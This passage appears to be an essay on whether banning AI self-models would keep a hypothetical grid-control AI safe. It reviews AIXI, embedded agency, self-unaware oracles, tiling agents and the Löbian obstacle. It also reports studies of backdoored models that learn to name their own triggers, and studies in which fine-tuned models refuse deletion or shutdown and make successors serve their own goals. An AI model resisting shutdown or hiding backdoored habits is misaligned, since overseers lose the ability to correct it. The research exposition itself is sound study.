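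The method has the usual weaknesses of behavioural models. A software update can make the record useless, and the AI can't tell which restart will fail unless something it records distinguishes that restart from the others. A finer method is for a system to rate its confidence in each answer. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger language models' ratings of their own answers are well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. The system could add these ratings to its record as another column. It is less clear whether a system can produce good ratings without examining its own reasoning.

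### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent devised by Marcus Hutter, shows what happens to a very capable agent without self-location. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step k:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. Each q is a program that might be the world, which takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. U is the computer that runs q, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that fit a given history, and a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent might observe and select the best action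 at every later step.

AIXI predicts its later choices by assuming that it will always pick the action with the highest expected reward. This assumption contains nothing about how AIXI works.

AIXI also never appears in its own hypotheses, because every q is a computable program and AIXI is not computable. Its actions always enter the world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to Alexei, who plays a video game with a controller and never has to think about himself. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it.

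Suppose a robot running an approximation to AIXI is about to drop an anvil on its own computer. It may be able to predict exactly how the case will buckle, and it might expect its camera to go dark. But it can't expect to stop acting, because in all of its hypotheses, actions continue at every step until m, whatever happens to the computer. *The Problem with AIXI* makes this point about "Cartesian" agents, named after Descartes's separation of mind and body, which don't recognise what serious damage to their hardware would mean even when they model that hardware accurately.

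*The Problem with AIXI* also discusses Hutter's suggested remedy, which is to have a human watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI would then learn to avoid anvils without understanding death. The objection is that some dangers come with no warning until it is too late. An agent can learn to back away from a volcano as the heat increases, but the edge of a cliff feels much like the rest of the cliff.

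Anything that learns by trial and error has some trouble with mistakes it can only make once, so this isn't purely a fault of AIXI. Self-location still helps, because a system that knows where it is can reason about such mistakes before making them. A person who has never fallen off a cliff can work out from a description why they shouldn't. The grid AI could do the same if its builders told it that its commands come from the computer at the north substation and stop if that computer stops. The ban permits this because it is a physical fact about a machine.

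Builders may not want to give the AI this fact, though, because the AI would then also know that its shutdown switch would end its influence. An agent like AIXI wouldn't recognise the switch as the end of its actions, although it could still learn to avoid the switch if low rewards had followed earlier shutdowns. If the system runs in a fixed building, people can guard the hardware themselves and leave the AI ignorant, but this would work less well for a robot.

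AIXI has the same problem that the grid AI has with untried switches. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

### Knowing one's own choice too well

Emmy can reason about herself, which creates a problem that Alexei never faces. To choose between two actions, she has to consider what would happen if she took each one. If she is already certain that she won't take action A, then A has probability zero, and the usual formula for the probability of a result B given A becomes 0/0.

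Demski and Garrabrant use the "five-and-ten problem" to show how badly this can go wrong. An agent that wants only money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code, and it searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

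1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It will then take the $5.
2. That makes P true. The first half is obviously true, and the second half counts as true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
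5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5.

Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. The agent fails because it knows its own decision procedure exactly, the kind of self-knowledge the ban restricts most. A behaviourist AI that predicts its choices only from a schedule or a track record couldn't construct this proof. It could still undervalue options it has never tried, but more experience can correct that.

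### The self-unaware oracle

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the safety researcher Steve Byrnes proposed building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with no concept of "me". The system would learn to predict hidden pieces of data from everything on the internet. It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running a new AI project, but it wouldn't conclude that it is that project, because nothing in its model of the world has a special label for itself, its actions or their effects.

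Such a system can't think about how to answer a user, so people query its model with ordinary software. To find a cure for cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The output might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people would then try that combination. Byrnes argues that a system that doesn't know it exists can't plan to manipulate anyone or protect itself.

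The oracle could help improve itself. Its users could hold up a giant mirror, tell it that the machine in the reflection is a self-unaware AI oracle, and ask how scientists might make this type of system better. The oracle would study that machine as it would any other.

This gets more complicated if the oracle keeps reading the news. After the cancer cure makes headlines, it learns that a famous oracle in Mexico answers medical questions, and starts predicting what that oracle will do. It can't do this perfectly, because that oracle is itself, and it would have to simulate itself simulating itself without end. Asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico will get a treatment from their oracle, and then guess the treatment. If it wrongly believed that the Mexican oracle was manipulative, it would give a manipulative answer. Byrnes thinks this error is very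 unlikely, but suggests asking for a cure found by a group with no access to AI oracles.

This design is almost the reverse of a behaviourist AI. It removes self-location but allows models of minds in any detail, including a third-person model of the system's own design. The mirror query defeats the ban's aim of making self-improvement less accessible, and nothing stops the oracle from simulating people. It also couldn't run a grid because, as Byrnes notes, a self-unaware system that takes actions would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting to that model.

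Shah accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from manipulation, but doubted that anyone could build one, objecting in the comments that "we have no idea how to do this". Shah also doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a system would turn out self-unaware. A system often predicts the world better if it takes its own effects on the world into account, so a search for the best predictor would tend to find one that does.

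Byrnes had called the post preliminary brainstorming, and corrected two of its claims. The first was that any fixed computation with no further input from its environment is self-unaware. The second was the assumption that if an idealised computer searched for the simplest program that predicts the internet, the result would contain no concept of itself. But the search selects a predictive program, and that program might have such a concept. The same question applies to modern language models, because engineers understand the training procedure much better than the program it produces.

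Another commenter argued that dangerous behaviour doesn't require self-awareness. A program that only tries to fill memory with zeros could stumble on a security flaw that gives it more memory, then on network requests that return many zeros, and end up flooding the internet with traffic. Byrnes distinguishes repeating a lucky accident, as evolving bacteria do, from choosing an action for its foreseen effects. Only foresight needs self-knowledge, and Byrnes considers accidents much easier to control. That seems right for a system that people watch closely, but it means that a lack of self-awareness is a partial safeguard at best.

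A 2023 proposal for "selfless agents" adapts the idea to language models that take actions. The model writes a thought, and a second call to the same model checks whether the thought refers to the system itself. If it does, the model tries again. Some thoughts, such as "prevent internet outages", protect the system without mentioning it, so a separate call must explain the reason for every action. The explanations go into a permanent memory, and the agent shuts down if a check finds a self-reference there.

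The proposal uses the same model as writer and checker, on the theory that a model can't consistently hide a reference it couldn't find itself. But a checker that is a copy of the writer will probably miss whatever the writer fails to recognise. The proposal includes no experiment. Its stated limitations are that an attacker could destroy the agent by making it aware of itself, that the design doesn't suit cars or appliances, and that the agent might build another agent without the restriction.

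Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), distinguish self-location from third-person description. An oracle might have an accurate model of the machine it runs on without realising that this machine produces its predictions. They would prefer such an oracle, but see only two ways to get one. Builders could find the self-concept inside a trained system and remove it, which would require much better tools for inspecting networks. Builders could also censor the training data so thoroughly that the system never works out that it exists, but it might infer this from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

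### Whether training can keep self-knowledge out

Censoring training data works for some subjects, such as medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from language models' training data. The filter worked better on larger models, and for the largest it reduced medical ability as much as making the training computation about 7,000 times less efficient. A model learns medicine mostly from medical text, but it can learn about its own habits without any text describing them.

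In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models to behave in certain ways, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it afterwards. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these set-ups on open models. One model learned to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which it steers a person into using a secret word without using the word itself. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained habit. Even when the researchers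 changed only a tiny part of a single layer, the models described their preference for risk in 100% of answers and their insecure code in 85%. In the word game, they did so in 66% of answers for one secret word and 56% for another.

A model that reports a taste for risk is modelling its own behaviour, which a behaviourist AI is allowed to do. The word game goes further, because its questions are about what the model wants the person to say, so a correct answer describes an aim.

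None of this shows that the models inspect their own reasoning. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. Perhaps training just pushes everything the model writes towards risk, including its answers about itself. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, which suggests separate pieces of self-knowledge rather than one general self-model.

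Models are worse at reporting habits that appear only in rare circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained seven versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with hidden behaviours. One answered in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker. Another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but gave safe recipes for other dishes. Models like these don't report such habits by default. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared each model's internal activity on its training examples with its activity on ordinary text, and trained a small add-on that keeps the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. With the add-on, they detected all seven behaviours. The method needs the original training data, so some of the information may come from the data rather than the model.

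*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) rewarded models for naming phrases that would trigger their own hidden behaviour. The models' score for identifying these triggers rose from at most 0.008 out of 1 before this training to between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. In four of five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. So a behaviourist AI could pass a test meant to confirm that it doesn't know its own habits, then learn them after a little more training.

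Builders can also change what a model reads about AI in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. For one model, they filtered out documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the main training data. For others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs behave badly or well in high-stakes situations.

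They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model must decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
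|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% |

The effects partly persisted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one.

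The added documents described other AIs, but they changed the models' own behaviour once a prompt had told the models that they were AIs too. Because the prompt told them this, the study doesn't show whether filtering could stop a model from working out that it is an AI. The filter also left in basic knowledge about AI. Filtering gave the model a weaker idea of how an AI behaves, and Tice and colleagues give this as the reason the filtered model's answers to most personality questions were closer to random guessing.

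Models trained without material about AI (31%) were safer than ordinarily trained models, but models given good examples (9%) were much safer still, which is the most awkward result for the ban. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never come across the reasons for and against harmful actions in such situations. The models were small, though, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a grid.

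### What the word "I" refers to

A language model that locates itself could do so in its file of trained numbers, one running process, its whole family of versions, its goal or its preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether the choice matters. They fine-tuned separate copies of five open models, each copy on one of these five answers, using 1,200 short dialogues per answer. The dialogues stated only what the model is and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed or implied a wish, a plan or a value judgement.

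They then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios. In one, a maintainer proposes to delete the model's parameters or end its process. In others, the model considers an identical copy or decides whether to approve making one.

| What the model learned that it is | Change in refusals to let that thing end | Calls an identical copy itself | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | under 1% | 15% |
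| Its trained parameters | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| Its running process | +52 points | 0% | 24% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 43% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% |

The models mostly became protective of what they had learned to call "I", and often less protective of everything else. Those that identified with their parameters usually refused to have them deleted, but approved their shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would carry on the work. This attitude extended to successors. Untrained models handed a new successor to the operator in 96% of answers, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their own continuation in 43–48%.

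These results are choices that models stated in invented scenarios, with one training run per model, and they may not carry over to how a system acts with real tools. But the training text contained no model of anyone's reasoning, so a ban on mind models would have allowed all of it. Builders who allow self-location because it is only a fact about a machine would still have to choose which fact to teach, and each of the five caused problems. Models taught to identify with a running process showed the least interest in copying but resisted being switched off most strongly.

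## Judging a successor without predicting its thoughts

Suppose the engineers who run the town's grid let the grid AI design its own replacement. The grid AI has to decide whether to trust the new version before switching it on. If the new version plans better, the grid AI can't predict what its replacement will do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes this limit, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves, but they could predict that it would probably win.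 As a chess program gets stronger, people become more confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

A reader objected below the entry that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. That is true, though it would take an absurd amount of time. But a behaviourist AI that worked through its successor's program step by step would be running the successor, and a running simulation is at the top of the ladder of models. The ban would therefore stop the grid AI from predicting its successor this way even if it had time to.

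### Approval on abstract grounds

Deep Blue's programmers reasoned about how the program searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a cognitive system, especially one similar to oneself, without being able to predict its exact outputs.

Ordinary planning already involves trusting a future self without predicting all its thoughts. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a person visiting a new city might plan the driving route but trust their future self to manage each step on foot. A chess program deciding whether to think for another minute is in a similar position. It would have no reason to continue if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it can't know what those thoughts will be.

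In the logical version of Vingean reflection, the successor's observations, internal states and actions appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases like "for every" and "there is". The grid AI might try to prove this:

*For every forecast the successor receives, and every command it then issues, the hospital keeps its power.*

The grid AI would not try to prove that its successor will see a price of £60 at noon and sell five megawatt-hours. A general statement about the successor is more useful, because it covers situations the grid AI hasn't thought of.

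In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares described the goal as enabling an agent to reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematics of AI alignment. Much of the early work concerned agents that act only on proofs. For such an agent, as LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains, trusting later agents means being able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

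### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the grid AI's proof system, a set of axioms and rules for deriving conclusions from them. Write S(b) for "command b is safe" and □P for "T proves P". The grid AI issues a command only if it can prove in T that the command is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Its argument for switching on the successor would go like this:

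1. The successor issues b only if it has found a proof in T of S(b). So if it issues b, then □S(b).
2. Whatever T proves is true. So □S(b) → S(b), for every command b.
3. Therefore every command the successor issues is safe.

The grid AI has to prove the middle step in T, which causes a problem even if everyone using T trusts it. By Löb's theorem, from the five-and-ten problem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. If T could prove the middle step for every command, it would therefore prove S(b) for every command, including "disconnect the hospital". If T can also prove that disconnecting the hospital is unsafe, it contains a contradiction, and in standard logic it can then prove anything.

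*Formalizing the presumption of independence* explains that a proof system can't show that its proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove that statement.

The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that T proves □P → P. Gödel's method for self-reference lets us construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L means. T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts, T proves P.
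2. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. T also proves □P → P, by assumption. So it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just L. So T has proved L.
5. By the reasoning in step 1, T proves P.

The trouble extends beyond agents that act on proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they allow self-referential sentences. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers build most of their models of agents on these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. Löb's theorem can also be useful, for instance when two programs that read each other's code use it to prove that they will cooperate.

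### Ways round it, and what they cost

An AI can get around this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Let T⁺ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An AI that reasons in T⁺ can, without contradiction, approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can only approve one that reasons in a still weaker system, so if the first AI starts ten levels up, the approvals end after ten generations. Each version may be faster and better informed than the last, but it relies on weaker mathematical assumptions.

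Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to accept particular conclusions as they come up, rather than vouch in advance for every conclusion the successor might reach. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean making some parts of its code unchangeable. The drawback is that the original agent never hands over full control, so its own speed and judgement still limit what the pair can do.

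An agent could also trust its successors without a reason. Demski and Garrabrant explain that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, because they fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the grid AI has to replace a worn transformer at some point. Today's version leaves the job to tomorrow's version, trusting it to make sure the job gets done. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them replaces the transformer, though all are confident that it will be replaced.

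The most promising approach is to replace proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* makes a related suggestion about systems that estimate quantities from arguments they may later have to revise. Such a system could raise its estimate of X as soon as it finds an argument that a good argument for X exists, and nothing like Löb's theorem seems to prevent this.

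Logical inductors are the best-developed example. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and keeps revising them as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2016, required that nobody with an efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a system which meets this condition comes to trust its later self. If Pₙ is its probability on day n and m is a later day, then roughly

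Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor conditions on later giving the statement φ a probability above 90%, it gives φ a probability of about 90% or more now. It doesn't need to predict how it will compute the later probability. The error shrinks to zero as n grows. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly to avoid paradoxes of self-reference.

This is close to what the grid AI needs, but the guarantee applies only in the long run. As Demski and colleagues note, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem also covers later beliefs but not later choices, so an agent would also need a theory of how to decide before it could trust a successor's choices.

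### A result for choices

Demski and colleagues give a preliminary result of that kind. They study when a property "tiles", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to change it in its later versions. Their agent follows an early version of updateless decision theory, which picks the response the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

Suppose it is nine in the morning, and the grid AI could rewrite itself so that it is certain to sell its stored power at noon. The argument that it gains nothing by this runs as follows:

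1. Rewriting itself to sell at noon is worth exactly as much as leaving its code alone and selling at noon anyway. This assumes that the world rewards what the AI does and not how it thinks.
2. That can't be worth more than the best possible combination of a morning action and a noon action.
3. The AI expects whatever its decision rule picks at noon to do as well as the noon half of that best combination.
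4. The AI knows that it will follow its decision rule at noon. So it can leave its code alone and expect to do just as well.

The AI never predicts what it will do at noon. It knows only that its choice will be the output of a certain rule. In this it also differs from the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which went wrong by reasoning from its exact source code.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that each rewrite may change only one later response and can't trigger further rewrites. The third step is also demanding, because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle.

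The theorem also has to rule out situations in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself, because such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green. It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, although green both times would pay twice as much as red both times.

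An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the third step. If the agent slightly misjudges the value of its later choice, the appeal of rewriting itself grows by at most the size of the error, and the note argues that such errors average out to zero as the agent learns. Relaxing the step requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or an obligation for the agent to keep exploring.

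None of this is ready for use on a real system, but it bears on whether the ban would survive. Demski and colleagues think it is generally implausible for a desirable property to tile (carry over from an AI to its successors) on its own, so builders have to make the argument for the whole design. The ban seems especially unlikely to tile on its own because it makes predictions less accurate, which gives an AI that values accurate predictions a motive to build a successor without it.

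### Whether abstract approval is a mind model

The grid AI's case for its successor rests on one claim, that the successor issues a command only after proving it safe. Taken literally, this claim is a mind model, because it attributes an aim and a way of reasoning to the successor and uses them to predict what it will do. It belongs on the rung of the ladder where an agent has an aim and pursues it well. People who want the ban to hinder self-improvement have another reason to count the claim as a mind model, because an AI that can tell which designs reliably pursue their aims knows something important about building minds.

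The claim doesn't describe any of the successor's particular thoughts. It would be equally true of a thousand successors that found their proofs in completely different ways. A one-sentence claim can't be conscious, and drawing conclusions from it doesn't involve running anyone's mind.

The claim about the successor's aims is probably a mind model that the allowed class should include. A behaviourist AI already seems to need a model of its own aims, and this is much the same model applied to a later version. It is harder to say how the grid AI could know that the claim is true. Deep Blue's programmers knew what their program was trying to do because they understood how it searched. If the grid AI has to read its successor's code and follow how the successor reaches conclusions, it is building the kind of detailed model that the ban excludes.

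It might avoid this by putting a gate between the successor and the switches. The gate would be a small program that checks the proof submitted with each command and blocks the command if the proof fails. The grid AI would then need to understand only the gate and could ignore how the successor works. For some dangers, the gate doesn't need proofs. It could calculate the current that each command would send down a power line and block any command that would exceed 400 amps. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in this case, because the grid AI can prove directly that the gate's arithmetic is correct.

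A gate like this works only for dangers that someone can reduce to a short calculation. It also can't show that the successor is any good, since a successor that never issues a command would pass every check. The grid AI would have to test the successor to find that out.

### Improving designs from test scores

Engineers improve AI systems mostly by trial and measurement. They change the training data or a setting, train the system, and check its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. A record of which changes lowered the loss is a behavioural model because it only links designs to results.

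In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how far an AI can get in roughly this way. The AI under test acts as a "Researcher", which describes experiments in words but never writes or sees code. A second AI, the "Coder", runs each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the measurements. The Researcher uses the report to design the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed.

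Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that nobody can train on them, but they published an example they didn't use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on good-quality text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share, with no filtering, and measure the loss in each.

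For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. Performance is measured as a compute multiplier, so an AI that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

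Two side experiments are more informative about the ban.

| System and conditions | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, sees only reports | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code itself | 0.80 |
| Opus 5.0, knows how the score works (four tasks) | 1.12 |
| Opus 5.0, score withheld (same four tasks) | 0.54 |

Keeping the Researcher away from the code made no measurable difference. Withholding the score roughly halved the multiplier, but the drop wasn't statistically significant with only four tasks. In almost every run without a score, the systems built their own test.

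Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Across 1,173 experiments, the models have so far closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Such a predictor is also a behavioural model, and a good one would let the grid AI skip experiments whose results it could guess.

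The results suggest that the feedback needed to improve an AI can consist almost entirely of scores. But they don't come from a test of a behaviourist AI, because the Researchers were ordinary language models trained on a great deal of text about people and about how neural networks learn. At least one task involved modelling human preferences, which a behaviourist AI should be bad at. The Coder also had to understand the code, even if the Researcher didn't.

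They also suggest that invention might be missing. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined known components, some significantly changed a component, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found no inventions either. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, and 72% of their submissions were combinations of known parts, so these tasks may not have required invention.

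The ban may matter more over a longer period. *Position*, a paper on self-improving agents, argues that to improve itself effectively, an agent must evaluate and adapt how it learns, and that current methods are too rigid to generalise across subjects or keep up as agents grow more capable. If so, the ban would eventually hold a system back. An AI could do some of this evaluation by noting which kinds of training have helped it before, but it couldn't investigate why they helped.

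Some qualities are also harder to score than others. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and counted how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Nobody can quickly measure the value of a safety proposal, so the test has to use people's judgement as the standard. A behaviourist AI would be at a particular disadvantage, because it can't build a detailed model of the judges.

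The ban makes self-improvement harder, as Yudkowsky hoped, but probably not by much. It prevents a system from finding and repairing faulty steps in its own reasoning, but still allows the method that engineers rely on most, and Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that AI systems are quickly getting better at that method. Builders who want to prevent self-improvement would do better to deny the system access to its own code and to spare computers on which it could train anything.

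A behaviourist AI could use test scores to make its successor more capable, but it couldn't examine the successor's thinking to check that the successor gets those scores for the right reasons. It couldn't distinguish a successor that has learned to behave well only in tests from one that always behaves well. If the ban permits improvement by trial and measurement, people would have to do the safety checks that the AI couldn't.

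### Candidates that might be conscious

Testing a successor means running it. If an AI compares 1,000 designs on 100 tests each and starts a fresh copy for every test, it runs and deletes 100,000 copies. If the designs are conscious, this is mindcrime on a large scale, even though the AI keeps only a table of scores.

Arbital separates this problem from that of accidentally building one conscious AI. Even if the current system is not conscious, it may consider future versions that would be, and considering them in enough detail could create conscious minds. The number of minds also matters, because someone might accept the moral risk of creating a single conscious AI for an important purpose and still refuse to create trillions that each exist for a moment.

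Abstract approval helps here because an AI can prove something about every command a successor might issue without running the successor. A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* makes a similar distinction between banning a hypothesis and banning ways of considering it. The AI could study the mathematical properties of a forbidden model without simulating it in any detail. But those studies are computations too, and would need clearance.

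A nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person, would provide that clearance. Builders could use several such tests together, because a program is safe to run if it passes any one of them. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs and leave only the difficult ones for slower tests.

To be useful, the predicate has to clear some complicated programs, which Arbital says include acceptable models of the AI's future versions. These are likely to be among the hardest cases. A table with 10,000 rows is easy to clear because it is simple, but a worthwhile successor is probably at least as complex as the system that designs it. It may also plan, monitor its own performance and represent itself, abilities that many people associate with consciousness.

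To clear such a program, builders need some firm knowledge about consciousness, but not a complete theory. If they knew one property that every conscious system must have, they could clear any successor that lacked it. For example, if consciousness required a system to feed its results back into itself, a program that passes information only forwards would be safe to run. Nobody is nearly as confident about any such property as the predicate requires.

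Another difficulty, which Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment on Arbital, is that the test might itself run a person. A test that runs the program carries this risk, but one that only analyses the code could cause the same harm. A complicated enough analysis might create a conscious process of its own, perhaps even when the program is harmless. That process could be quite unlike anything in the program. The AI can't first use the predicate to check the predicate, because that check is another computation that needs checking.

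Builders can stop this regress by starting with a test so simple that people can see it is harmless, like one that counts the rows of a table. But a test that simple will clear only simple programs. Builders would then need a chain of tests, each simple enough for the previous one to clear and powerful enough to clear a more complicated program, until one could clear a successor. Nobody has built such a chain or shown that one exists.

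A much easier but partial precaution would be for the grid AI to save every candidate it tests. Arbital suggests storing any possible people that the system computes, instead of discarding them, in a different plan where an AI helps people understand consciousness. If some of the grid AI's candidates turned out to be people, somebody could start them again, but this would do nothing about what they had gone through during the tests.

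## Dealing with rival AI agents without modelling their minds

The grid AI will also meet AI systems with aims of their own, such as a trading agent that profits whenever the town overpays for power. It can't inspect these rivals or put a gate on their commands. The ban restricts working out what a rival is planning, but game theory offers ways to deal with rivals that need much less reasoning about their minds.

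### Worst-case play

Suppose the grid AI and the trading agent each choose to trade in the morning or the evening, without seeing the other's choice. The trading agent loses whatever the grid AI gains.

| Grid AI's gain | Rival picks morning | Rival picks evening |
|---|---|---|
| Grid AI picks morning | 3 | −1 |
| Grid AI picks evening | −2 | 1 |

The grid AI can protect itself by choosing at random. If it picks the morning with probability 3/7, its average gain is:

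- (3/7 × 3) − (4/7 × 2) = 1/7 if the rival picks the morning;
- −(3/7 × 1) + (4/7 × 1) = 1/7 if the rival picks the evening.

So the grid AI gains 1/7 per round on average against any opponent, even one that knows these odds. No other strategy guarantees more, because a rival that picks the morning with probability 2/7 can hold the grid AI to 1/7 whatever it does. The calculation requires only the payoffs, not a model of how the rival thinks.

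If the grid AI knew that the rival always picks the morning, it would do the same and gain 3 per round, almost 2.9 more than it gets without modelling the rival at all. A behaviourist AI can gain at least part of that difference, because a table of the rival's past choices would reveal the habit. But once the grid AI always picks the morning, the rival can switch to the evening, and the grid AI loses 1 per round until its table reflects the change.

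### Poker without reading the opponent

Two poker programs have beaten top professionals mostly without reading their opponents. One of them, Libratus, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hand, which comes to about 17,600 big blinds over the match.

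Libratus learned its basic strategy by playing against itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, a quantity called regret, and then chose the actions with the most regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Playing an equilibrium strategy in such a game is worst-case play, because it secures the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent.

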